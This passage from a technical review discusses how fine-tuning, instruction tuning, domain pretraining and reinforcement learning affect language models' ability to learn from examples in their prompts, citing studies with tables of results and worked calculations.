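The prediction still contains the correct answer for the trained task, θ₀·x, but the layer divides it by n + 1. The other terms depend on the examples' inputs, not on x. With many examples, those terms average out to zero, so the whole prediction goes to zero too. The model therefore fails on the task it memorised, even though the examples agree with that task.

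### Training only the value matrix

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose freezing Q and training only V. The model can then no longer make the second bracket constant. The zero-shot error is lowest when v is θ₀/(d + 4), where it equals 2/(d + 4) if θ₀ has length 1 and there is no noise. Zero-shot training leaves u at 1, because u multiplies the examples' answers and so has no effect on prompts without examples. As the number of examples of a task θ grows, the prediction approaches (θ + θ₀/(d + 4))·x, which is the right answer plus a small bias towards the trained task.

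Another version adds a loss on prompts that contain examples of θ₀. This lowers u to (d + 3)/(d + 4), which exactly cancels the bias on the trained task but increases the error on other tasks.

The table gives squared errors for d = 16, with no noise and tasks of length 1, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. The few-shot values are the limits as the number of examples goes to infinity. The opposite task is −θ₀, which reverses the sign of every answer.

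| Training | Zero-shot, trained task | Few-shot, trained task | Few-shot, opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix only | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Value matrix, with added few-shot loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the examples contribute 0.95θ₀ on the trained task and the stored bias adds 0.05θ₀, for a total of exactly θ₀. On the opposite task, the examples contribute −0.95θ₀ and the bias still adds 0.05θ₀, for a total of −0.90θ₀. This differs from the correct value, −θ₀, by 0.10θ₀, so the squared error is 0.01θ₀².

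On their conference poster, Lee and colleagues recommend training only the value matrix to preserve in-context learning in general, and using the added loss when only examples from the trained field matter. They also trained linear attention layers on tasks with five numbers, a little noise and 20 examples per prompt, and the errors on the trained task matched the formulas.

### With a realistic number of examples

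We can also calculate the error on the trained task for shorter prompts, which the limits don't show. We use the same formulas with d = 16, and set w to 1 for the model with all weights trained.

| Training | No examples | 5 | 20 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 2.39 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0 |
| All weights | 0 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Value matrix only | 0.1 | 2.61 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.0025 |

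With five examples, the ranking reverses, and the fully trained model has the lowest error of the three. Even the pretrained model does worse with 1 to 14 examples than with none. Five examples cannot determine 16 unknown numbers, and training adapted the pretrained model to long prompts, so its predictions depend too heavily on the few answers it has. Scaling its predictions down to suit five examples would cut its error to 0.77.

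This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' point that a pretrained model needs enough examples before they help. But users of language models often provide about five examples, and the theory's clearest results apply to far longer prompts. How many examples are enough depends on how much the model has to learn from them. Recognising that a text is a medicine leaflet might take two, as in the earlier calculation with *Nebenwirkungen*, while learning a new rule could take many more.

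### A test on a language model

Lee and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in practice by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has three billion weights, on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU. The training answers included explanations written by GPT-4.1 mini. They applied LoRA to different attention matrices and tested each version on humanities and on other subjects, both with no examples and with seven. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

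| Matrices trained | Humanities, no examples | Humanities, 7 examples | STEM, no examples | STEM, 7 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.62 | 70.13 | 70.69 | 71.77 |
| Query, key and value | 69.30 | 66.06 | 68.27 | 66.72 |
| Value | 70.21 | 67.75 | 65.22 | 71.35 |
| Value, with added few-shot loss | 69.62 | 68.36 | 52.25 | 65.29 |
| Key | 66.42 | 69.06 | 70.76 | 74.07 |
| Query | 66.05 | 68.57 | 67.42 | 71.17 |

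Training all three matrices raised the zero-shot humanities score by 5.69 points and lowered the seven-shot score by 4.07. Training only the value matrix raised the zero-shot score slightly more and lowered the seven-shot score by 2.38. On science and technology questions with seven examples, the value-only model almost matched the original, while the model with all three matrices trained lost 5.05 points. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts.

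The value-only model still became worse at using examples, which raised the original model's humanities score by 6.51 points but lowered the value-only model's by 2.46. This is consistent with the theory, in which the value-only model needs far more examples before they help on the trained task. In the case with 16 numbers, 100 examples cut the pretrained model's error from 1 to 0.17 but raised the value-only model's from 0.1 to 0.19.

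The results for the other matrices fit the theory less well. Training only the key matrix hurt the seven-shot scores less than training only the value matrix, although under the theory the model uses examples through its query and key matrices. Key-only training also taught the model less, raising its zero-shot humanities score by only 2.81 points, so a fair comparison would stop each run at the same zero-shot score.

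The added few-shot loss improved the seven-shot humanities score by 0.61 points over value-only training and lowered the science score by 6.06, which fits the predicted trade-off. But it also cut the zero-shot science score from 65.22 to 52.25. The theory does not explain this drop, because in its solution the added loss leaves zero-shot predictions unchanged.

The test set had only 1,000 questions across four groups of subjects. If the groups were equal in size, the advantage of value-only training is about four questions on seven-shot humanities and about 12 on science. The published standard errors are below one point, but they measure only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions.

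Qwen had probably already learned a lot about the subjects in MMLU, so Lee and colleagues also tested a task it was unlikely to know, judging how many words a question contained. With seven examples, the value-only model scored 47.76% and the model with all three matrices trained scored 46.57%. They call this result supportive but not conclusive.

### How far the theory reaches

The theory compares finished solutions, but real fine-tuning usually stops long before the loss reaches its minimum, and this difference could matter a great deal. In the case with 16 numbers, the first step of gradient descent changes only v, because the gradients for q and M are proportional to v, which starts at zero. At that step, the gradient on v has length 36. By the time v reaches θ₀/20, the zero-shot error has fallen from 1 to 0.1, the gradient on M is zero, and the gradient on q is only 0.01.

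A short run with all weights free could therefore leave the model close to the value-only solution, with its few-shot ability almost intact. M would shrink only if training continued long enough to remove the last tenth of the error. The Adam optimiser would probably shorten this delay, because its step size depends much less on the size of the gradient. Measuring few-shot error throughout a run would show when the damage begins.

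Leaving out softmax changes the speed, and the theory's explanation of why zero-shot training erases M also depends on this omission. If a prompt contains a single item, softmax gives it an attention weight of exactly 1, whatever the query and key matrices are. The second bracket would then already be constant, and zero-shot training would not change those matrices. Real prompts contain many tokens even when they contain no examples, so training can still change how the tokens of an instruction and a sentence attend to one another.

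Softmax attention could also reduce the effect of examples on a memorised task. Linear attention divides the stored answer by n + 1 as the prompt grows, whereas a softmax head can keep nearly all its weight on the new input. Examples would then tend to have little effect on the model's output instead of making it fail. This is closer to what Alves and colleagues saw in translation, where examples barely changed most outputs but ruined a few.

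A language model also has many layers, and its feed-forward layers can store a task without any change to attention. The theory would predict that freezing the query and key matrices protects in-context learning. Llama 2 kept nearly all its response to example labels when He and Hu froze its attention weights, but it also kept most of that response when they froze the feed-forward layers and let attention change. Freezing either part limits how much training can change the model, so neither result shows that the damage occurs in the query and key matrices.

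Linear attention has another limit that matters for the small transformers. Its prediction multiplies only three quantities from the prompt, so it can express the simple general method but not the complicated one that recognises a long list of training tasks. Turnbull and Simon point out that such a model cannot lose its general method to memorisation during pretraining. Lee and colleagues' theory therefore describes what happens when the training prompts stop containing examples, but the slow fading that occurs while the examples are still there needs a separate explanation.

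## Whether broad instruction tuning, domain text and reinforcement learning have the same effect

Most of the losses described so far followed training on one task, such as translation, or on several tasks in sequence. If narrow data were the whole cause, broader training should leave a model's use of examples intact. Instruction tuning covers many kinds of requests. Continued pretraining targets no particular task and only trains the model to predict more text, usually from a new field or language. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable.

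Broad training data does little to protect few-shot ability. Instruction tuning improves some of the ways a model uses its prompt and weakens others. Continued pretraining on billions of words of ordinary Basque text badly damaged one model's few-shot ability. Direct evidence on reinforcement learning is scarce.

### Instruction tuning and unfamiliar labels

The best evidence that training on many tasks can help comes from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, in which Jerry Wei and colleagues tested PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, with the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar". Flan-PaLM with eight billion weights nearly matched PaLM with 62 billion, and small models gained the most from instruction tuning.

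He and Hu got the opposite result with Llama-2-7B, which followed arbitrary labels less after training on a broad mix of instructions. Flan-PaLM's training data included prompts with solved examples, so it had been trained on the skill that the test measures. That may explain the difference, although the models and training data also differed in other ways.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an early instruction-tuned model, did not resist reversed labels as Flan-PaLM did. Its accuracy was 90.3% with correct examples and 22.5% when every label was reversed, so it followed the reversed labels more than three quarters of the time. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing. Jerry Wei and colleagues did not attribute the difference to instruction tuning, because they could not tell whether the two model families had the same base model.

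Both situations occur in translation. A glossary entry for a new product is like the label "foo", because the model hasn't learned a competing translation. An entry that replaces a familiar term with an unusual one is closer to a reversed label, and a model tuned like Flan-PaLM might be more likely to ignore it.

### Finding a fact in the prompt

To learn a task from examples, a model has to infer a rule that the prompt never states. Often the prompt instead contains the answer, as when someone pastes in a leaflet and asks for the dose, and the model has to find the right sentence and rely on it. A model could be good at one of these skills and bad at the other, so a decline in using supplied text is only indirect evidence about few-shot learning.

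Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested the second skill in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside a long, irrelevant text, asked about it, and counted how many of the sentence's key words appeared in the answer. They ran 400 versions of the test, varying the length of the text and the position of the sentence, on eight base models and their official instruction-tuned counterparts.

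Six of the eight tuned models scored lower than their base models when the prompt had the usual chat markers, which separate the user's text from the model's reply. One fell from 100% to 84.7%, and Llama-2-13B fell from 98.9% to 91.5%. All eight tuned models did better without the markers, so most of the ability had survived tuning, but the chat format interfered with it. The same two models scored 99.3% and 96.1% without the markers.

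Wang and colleagues suspected that the tuned models had learned to attend less to text marked as the user's. In each model they examined the attention head in a middle layer that gave the most weight to the user's text. Adding the markers reduced that weight and increased the weight on the beginning of the reply. They then raised the weight on the user's text by hand, in one head per layer. Llama-2-13B's score rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, which closed a little under half of the gap to its 95.8% score without markers. They chose the strength of the adjustment using the same test, which probably made it look more effective. On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, the score fell slightly.

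The bias may come from the training data, because most replies in it do not depend on text the user supplied. Wang and colleagues scored each reply by how much attention a small tuned model gave to the user's text while producing it. At a threshold of 0.6, only 10% of requests in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM counted as depending on the user's text. These shares are rough, because attention is an unreliable guide to what a model uses and lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the WizardLM share to 34%.

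To reduce this problem, the researchers added a special token to those requests during training. Users can add it when they want an answer based on text they provide. Accuracy on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, improved by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The largest change on the hidden-sentence test was for Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, which rose from 33.8% to 70.1%. But the same model's rating for general conversation fell from 6.49 to 5.74 out of 10, and ratings fell in two other cases.

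### When the prompt contradicts the model's knowledge

A harder test is whether a model will accept a statement that conflicts with what it learned in pretraining. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) measured this ability throughout instruction tuning. They tested models on altered biographies of 500 real people, passages about invented world events, and requests to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

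Llama-2-7B's average reliance on the prompt rose from 30% to 60% early in instruction tuning, then fell to about 35%. Its scores on standard tests kept improving throughout. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause. Pythia and Mistral models showed the same rise and fall, which Goyal and colleagues call context-parametric inversion.

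The loss is measured from the peak, so testing Llama-2-7B only before and after training would have shown a gain of about five points.

Goyal and colleagues narrowed down the cause with several controlled experiments. When they removed training items that mentioned countries or capitals, the model still became less willing to accept false capitals. Keeping only the items that came with a passage did not prevent this either. But when they removed the quarter of the items whose answers the model could predict best without the passage, its reliance on context barely dropped. The harmful items were therefore those in which the passage repeated something the model already knew.

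A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how such items could have little effect at first and dominate later. One training item asks which instrument Emmy played, which the model can learn only from the passage. Another asks which instrument Einstein played, which the model already knows. Suppose that more attention to the passage raises the score of the right answer for Emmy and lowers it by the same amount for Einstein, because the name "Einstein" is a stronger clue than the passage. If p is the model's probability of the right answer on a given item, training pushes attention to the passage by 1 − p on the Emmy item and by −(1 − p) on the Einstein item.

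| Stage | p for Emmy | p for Einstein | Push from Emmy | Push from Einstein | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05 | 0.90 | +0.95 | −0.10 | +0.85 |
| Later | 0.95 | 0.70 | +0.05 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

Early in training, the model makes large errors about Emmy and learns to use the passage. After that, most of the remaining errors come from items like Einstein's, and training on them shifts the model's attention back to the name. Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer.

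The remedies were only partly effective. Adding items with deliberately altered facts, equal to 10% of the training set, improved results on the biographies but not on the sayings, and it lowered accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. Training only the query and key matrices helped with the invented world events but not with the other two tests.

That last remedy is the reverse of the one Lee, Sohn and Lee proposed for few-shot learning, which freezes the query and key matrices and trains the value matrix. Goyal and colleagues want to stop the value matrix from storing more facts that could compete with the prompt, while Lee, Sohn and Lee want to preserve the comparison between a new input and the examples. A method that preserves one use of the prompt could therefore fail to preserve the other.

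### How the contradiction is presented

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each prompt contained a false claim, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, either in a single sentence or in a short, coherent passage about his basketball career. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

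| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models had become more likely to reject claims stated without support, but they still accepted almost any claim that came with some supporting detail. For general knowledge, rejecting an unsupported falsehood is an improvement. But a glossary entry is also stated without support, and a client who has chosen an unusual translation wants the model to accept it. These tests did not include terminology, so it is unknown whether the tuned models would also be more likely to reject glossary entries.

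Mostly the same attention heads controlled the choice before and after tuning. Disabling the five heads that most favoured the prompt cut the base models' use of the false fact by 31 to 83 percentage points, while disabling random heads in the late layers had almost no effect. Instruction tuning seems to have changed how strongly these heads acted without replacing them. The finished models had also received any other training their developers used, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a single stage.

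More recent models still lose accuracy when the supplied text contradicts what they learned in training. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 56% in such cases.

The content of the instruction data can change this considerably. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained copies of three base models on instructions with supporting passages and other copies on instructions without them. When a test supplied a passage, the copies trained with passages scored 3.8 to 6.3 points higher on average over 11 datasets. On questions whose passages contradicted common knowledge, Llama 2 was 75.1% accurate after training with passages and 54.1% accurate after training without them.

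The copies trained with passages did worse when a question came without one and they had to rely on memory. A roughly equal mix of the two kinds of data gave the best balance in a single model, but keeping two models and choosing between them based on whether there was a passage worked better. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, fine-tuned on health, law, economics and psychology. More context during training made the models better at using helpful passages, but generally less accurate when the passage was missing or wrong.

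The effect of instruction tuning on how a model uses its prompt depends largely on whether the training data includes requests that the model can answer only by reading information in the prompt.

### Training on text from a field

A hospital or bank might instead continue pretraining a model on documents from its field, which don't have to be formatted as questions and answers. Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) did this with LLaMA-7B in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, using medical abstracts, financial news and court opinions. They then prompted the model with tasks from the same field.

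The medical average fell from 44.2 to 41.7, even though the model had learned something from the abstracts. Its score on a test of medical knowledge rose slightly, from 36.5 to 36.9. When the researchers fine-tuned both versions on the tasks themselves, the one trained on abstracts scored 66.5 and the other scored 64.2. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training on the raw text added knowledge but made the model worse at responding to prompts.

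They call the damage drastic, but the change varied widely. The average score fell by only one point in finance and rose in law, while a 13-billion-parameter model lost 3.9 points on the medical tasks. These scores cover prompted tasks in general, so they do not show how much the model gained from examples before or after the training.

To remedy this, the researchers turned each document into a reading exercise. Software searched the text for phrases such as "therefore" and "is defined as", and used them to write questions that were placed after the document. The training data also included general instructions.

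| Field | Original model | Raw text | General instructions only | Reading exercises with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 44.2 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 47.3 |
| Finance | 58.6 | 57.6 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| Law | 34.2 | 35.0 | 37.8 | 38.5 |

General instructions alone produced most of the improvement in finance and law. The reading exercises mattered more in medicine, where training on instructions without any medical text slightly lowered the score.

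A broader comparison found that medical training often brought no benefit. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical language models with the models they were built from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, from up to 110 combinations of layout and examples, so that a prompt designed for one model would not disadvantage the other.

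On medical knowledge questions, the comparison covered seven of the ten medical models. Without examples, the medical model was significantly better than its base model in 9.0% of cases and significantly worse in 34.8%. With three examples, the figures were 12.4% and 38.2%, so on average medical training was no more harmful with examples than without them. Individual models varied widely. Meditron-7B did worse than its base model on four of 13 datasets without examples and on ten with them, while OpenBioLLM-70B did worse on three without examples and on none with them.

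Much of the harm came from answer format. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the models to the permitted answer letters, the share of significant losses dropped to 14.6% both with and without examples. Some of the medical models could produce the right answer, but not in a form the scoring software accepted.

Jeong and colleagues also report that, on clinical notes, the medical models lost in 56.7% of three-shot cases and 36.0% of zero-shot cases. Several of the zero-shot datasets had notes too long to fit into a prompt alongside examples, so this comparison does not show that adding examples caused the higher loss rate.

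### Few-shot ability during language training

Medical questions test both knowledge and the ability to learn from a prompt. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) introduces a test that needs almost no knowledge. A prompt might pair the list "85, 24, 63" with 85 and "29, 47, 79" with 79, then give another list. The model has to infer from the examples that it should return the largest number. In other versions, the correct answer is the smallest number, the only even number, or the letter that comes first in the alphabet. None of the prompts includes an instruction.

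Elhady and colleagues continued pretraining four models on 4.7 billion tokens of Basque. They trained one copy of each model on Basque alone and another on a mixture that was 20% English.

| Model | Before training | Basque only | Basque and English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.67% | 20.12% | 43.43% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.23% | 29.43% | 47.80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.32% | 41.19% | 42.04% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.90% | 43.59% | 50.23% |

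Llama 2 7B fell almost to zero within the first few steps and only partly recovered over the thousands that followed. A model that picked a random item from each list would score about 31%, since five of the seven tasks use three items and two use four. Scores of 20% and near zero mean that the model often failed to return any item from the list, so it had lost more than the ability to find the rule.

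Perplexity, the usual measure of training progress, did not reveal the problem. It is lower when a model predicts text better, and on Basque it was 3.58 for the copy trained without English and 3.35 for the copy trained with it. But on Basque exam and reading questions, nearly all with five examples in the prompt, the copies scored 28.89% and 34.14% respectively.

This experiment counts against narrowness as a general explanation, because the Basque collection covered many subjects and had no fixed output format. Names and terms also recur within Basque documents, which weakens the idea that such repetition is why ordinary text protects few-shot ability. How unfamiliar the text is may matter more. Llama 2 7B predicted Basque very poorly before this training (perplexity 23.64), whereas Llama 3.1 8B started at 2.18 and lost almost nothing. However, Gemma 2 started at 2.28 and still lost eight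 points, so familiarity cannot be the only factor.

English text mattered most at the start of training. With English in only the first tenth, Llama 2 7B still scored 42.94% on the lists and did slightly better on the Basque questions than with English throughout. Training with LoRA on Basque alone also preserved the few-shot score, but the model barely improved on Basque tasks. Training on Arabic lowered the few-shot score more. Even with English throughout, the same model scored only 32.60% on the lists, hardly better than choosing items at random.

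### Reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model produce answers it would otherwise almost never write. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model generates during training, which is a reason to expect it to change the model less.

The "True" or "False" task from the experiments with mT5 shows the difference. At the start of that calculation, the model gave each word a probability of 0.01, and supervised training pushed up the score of each by 0.49 on average. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the average push on the score of token i is

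pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the token's probability, rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ is the average reward over all the model's answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. When the answer is "True", r̄ is 0.01, so the push on "True" is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, and the push on "False" is slightly negative. Averaged over both kinds of question, each word gets a push of about 0.005, a hundredth of the push in supervised training. If the model already gave each word a probability of 0.5, the push on the correct one would be 0.25, half of the supervised value.

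Reinforcement learning should therefore be much slower to impose a format that the model rarely uses, and only moderately slower to strengthen one it already uses. Many practical algorithms rescale the rewards, which can reduce this difference. Few-shot ability may still be lost, because if none of the training prompts contain examples, neither reinforcement learning nor supervised training rewards the model for using them.

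*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* argues that reinforcement learning can restore some of the performance on unfamiliar problems that models lose during supervised fine-tuning. However, doing well on such problems is different from learning a new rule from a prompt.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) comes closer to the question because it compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning when evidence conflicts with an earlier belief. None of the earlier studies it reviews on such conflicts in AI agents had made this comparison. In the experiments with handwritten characters, models relied more on memory for what they had seen often, but here they held on less firmly to the rules they had been exposed to most when evidence contradicted them. Conclusions from small transformers may therefore not carry over to agents that gather evidence over time.

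### Reasoning models and examples

Developers use reinforcement learning heavily to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025, the developers of DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known reasoning models, advised users to describe the task directly and leave out examples, because few-shot prompts lowered the model's scores.

That advice concerns only the finished model, so it does not show that reinforcement learning damaged the model's ability to learn from examples. R1 may also have had little to gain from them. A worked solution to a mathematics problem can show a base model what kind of answer to produce, but a reasoning model already works step by step. A short solution might even do harm if the model copies its brevity and reasons less. Comparing examples that have long solutions with examples that have short ones would test this.

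Arbitrary labels would be a better test, because a model can't work out what "foo" means by reasoning without the examples. Reversed labels would also be useful. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* cites research from 2025 in which reasoning models followed familiar patterns instead of explicit instructions, so they might also follow those patterns when the examples contradict them, as Flan-PaLM did.

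Examples can still help models newer than R1 with specialised wording, as they did for Qwen3-8B in tests by Bouthors and colleagues. They ran the model with extended reasoning off, so the result does not show whether examples would also help with it on.

R1 is now well behind the leading models, and its developers' advice may not apply to them. Outsiders cannot measure how training changed the use of examples in the strongest closed models, because the companies do not release the base versions. Wang and colleagues left such models out of their comparison for this reason. A user can still decide whether to include a client's examples by comparing a current model's output with and without them.

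## Fine-tuning with examples in the training prompts

Alves and colleagues largely stopped examples from harming their fine-tuned translation models by putting examples in the training prompts too. Other teams have used the same method, and some report better results than with prompting or ordinary fine-tuning alone. But a model trained this way can still make poor use of a helpful example, depending on which examples its training prompts contained.

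### The two training objectives

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the average, over all the training pairs, of

−log P(y | x)

where x is an input, such as an English sentence, and y is its correct output. Training with prompt examples lowers the average of

−log P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

The k solved pairs come from the same training data. With k = 0, the two objectives are identical.

The second formula does not specify how to choose the k pairs. Most early work drew them at random. Later studies, such as *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Domain-specific Machine Translation* (2024), picked pairs similar to the input. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, show that each method has its own weakness.

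A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a training set of 50,000 sentence pairs contains ten close matches for a given sentence. If each prompt includes five pairs drawn at random, about one prompt in 1,000 will contain a close match. In the rest, the examples show little beyond the layout and the target language, which the model soon learns anyway, so nearly all the improvement has to come from changes to its weights. If the prompt always contains the most similar pairs, the model may lower the loss quickly by copying from them, and it then learns less of the task in its weights.

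### From many tasks to one

Random examples work better when the task keeps changing. In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million weights, on dozens of tasks at once. For each training step, they picked a task, drew 17 solved examples of it, and trained the model to produce the last answer given the last input and the other 16 examples. They then tested the model on tasks it had not been trained on. Because the task changed from prompt to prompt, the model needed the examples to identify the task, even if none of the examples resembled the final input.

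Min and colleagues tested a model on 26 tasks with 16 examples in each prompt. It averaged 38.2 before fine-tuning and 43.3 after fine-tuning on 61 other tasks with examples in the prompts. A copy trained on the same 61 tasks without examples, and tested without them, averaged 35.6. They repeated the comparison with six other ways of dividing the tasks into training and test sets. Training with examples raised the few-shot score by 5 to 15 points in four of the seven cases and barely changed or slightly lowered it in the other three. A variant that computes how probable the input is given each possible answer improved in all seven.

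In 2023, Reinauer and colleagues trained a small English-to-German translation model to use examples, choosing the translation pairs most similar to each sentence. The model receives the examples' German translations as the beginning of its own output and continues from there. The table shows BLEU scores.

| Training | Medical, no example | Medical, one example | Legal, no example | Legal, one example |
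|---|---|---|---|---|
| General translation | 43.5 | 42.3 | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| Then text from the field, without examples | 47.8 | 7.1 | 50.7 | 51.1 |
| Then news and text from the field, both with examples | not reported | 52.9 | not reported | 58.1 |

After the medical training without examples, adding one example to the prompt made the model return an empty translation for 63.1% of the sentences. It had probably learned to stop after a single German sentence, and the example already supplied one. When the training prompts included examples, it never returned an empty translation. Reinauer and colleagues also added a marker between sentences, which may have helped.

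Moslem and colleagues used this method to fine-tune a large language model, Mistral 7B, on 20,000 Spanish-to-English medical translations, setting 1,000 of these aside to monitor training. Half of the prompts contained no example and half contained one similar translation pair. To show how fine-tuning changed the benefit of an example, the study reports COMET scores (multiplied by 100 here) with and without an example, both before and after fine-tuning.

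| Mistral 7B | No example | One similar example | Few-shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.56 | 76.37 | 6.81 |
| After fine-tuning | 77.44 | 79.62 | 2.18 |

Moslem and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning significantly improved the model's in-context learning. The few-shot score rose by 3.25 points, but the gain from adding an example to the prompt shrank by two thirds, mainly because the model had become much better at translating without an example. They did not train a second copy on prompts without examples, so it is unclear how much the examples in training contributed. They also trained and tested the model only on medical text, although examples might matter more in an unfamiliar field.

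### Writing tasks and classification tasks

In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models gained little from examples in their prompts. To try to remedy this, they fine-tuned copies of the model on 2,000 items with one or two examples in each prompt. On the two tasks that required writing text, these copies did about as well as copies fine-tuned without examples on data like the training data, and better on unfamiliar data. A copy trained to summarise news with one example in each prompt also beat the base model on PeerRead, a set of scientific papers and their reviews.

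Training with examples gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning on the three tasks that required choosing a label, and the training loss stayed higher. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model tended to copy a label from the prompt, since the examples together contained every label it might need. The classification models trained with examples were still better at writing text than those trained without, so the examples did reduce format specialisation. In the mT5 experiment, by contrast, one example per prompt gave no protection.

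Yang and colleagues also found that training with examples changed the weights 7% less on one writing task and 20% less on the other. They suggest that this preserved more of what the model already knew. However, they reported each fine-tuned model's best score with or without examples, so a higher score does not necessarily mean the model used its prompt better.

In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Jörg Bornschein and colleagues at Google DeepMind report much better results on classification. They compared prompting, ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with examples in the prompts on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. They used three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, and most tasks had no more than 150 training examples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

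| Method | 2B, 30 examples | 9B, 30 | 27B, 30 | 2B, 150 examples | 9B, 150 | 27B, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Training with prompt examples | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

Prompting did no better when more examples were available. Ordinary fine-tuning improved a lot but started lower, and training with prompt examples beat both at every size. With 150 examples, the nine-billion-weight model trained this way also beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much stronger model at the time, which scored 76.6% with prompting alone. Replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA made little difference. On 11 further classification tasks, training with prompt examples beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.8 to 6.6 points.

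Part of this advantage may come from how Bornschein and colleagues computed the loss. They trained the model on every answer in the prompt, including the examples' answers, so each step used several answers instead of the one used in ordinary fine-tuning. They note that the number of examples therefore acts somewhat like batch size, the number of items per training step. They also had far less data than Yang and colleagues, which could explain why the two teams disagree about classification.

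A more important limit is that the examples in the test prompts came from the training set, so they gave the model no new information. The results show that the method is a very good way to learn a task from little data, but they don't show that the trained model can pick up a new term from its prompt.

### Scores for close and distant examples

Malu and colleagues designed their tests to measure that ability. They fine-tuned four open models with one to eight billion weights (two Llama models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) to translate from English into German, Lithuanian, Hindi and Tamil, using 50,000 sentence pairs for each language. They then tested the models in each language on general text and on text from a specialised field, such as medical documents for German and court documents for Hindi, for a total of 32 configurations.

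In each configuration, the researchers compared the original model with four fine-tuned versions. The first was trained without examples, the second with random examples, and the third with the pairs that BM25 ranked as most similar. BM25 is a search method that scores shared words and gives rare words more weight. The fourth was trained on a mixture they designed. For the last three versions, each training prompt contained zero to five examples.

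For testing, Malu and colleagues gave the models prompts with five examples, chosen in four ways:

- five random pairs
- the five most similar pairs
- four random pairs and the single most similar one
- four random pairs and a paraphrase of the test sentence, together with its correct translation

They then grouped all the results by how closely the nearest example resembled the test sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

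Models trained with random examples got almost the same COMET score whether or not the prompt contained a close example. When it did, they scored worse than models trained without any examples, which scored worse than the original models. So a method meant to preserve in-context learning damaged the ability to use a close example more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

The models trained with similar examples improved as the examples became more relevant, but when no close example was available, they did worse than every other fine-tuned version in most configurations. The mixture was among the best methods at all levels of similarity.

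The highest level favours copying unusually strongly, because the paraphrase came with the exact reference translation and a model could get a nearly perfect score by repeating it. This resembles a translation memory that contains the same sentence in slightly different words, but it does not test whether a model can take one term from an otherwise different sentence.

Malu and colleagues also tested models on turning questions into queries in SQL, the standard database language, which is harder to do by copying. A close example might ask about molecule KAC16 when the new question is about molecule TR183, so the model has to reuse the query but change the name. Across 11 databases, when the test prompt included a close example, models trained with random examples again did worse than models trained without examples. The mixture did best at every level. Training with similar examples did no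 harm when the test prompt lacked a close match, probably because the training set was small and the most similar example was often not very similar.

The researchers also tested the methods on requests in Spanish, German and French that the model had to convert into structured commands. Fine-tuning with random examples led to lower scores when a close match was present, and fine-tuning with similar examples led to lower scores when the nearest match was distant or only moderately close.

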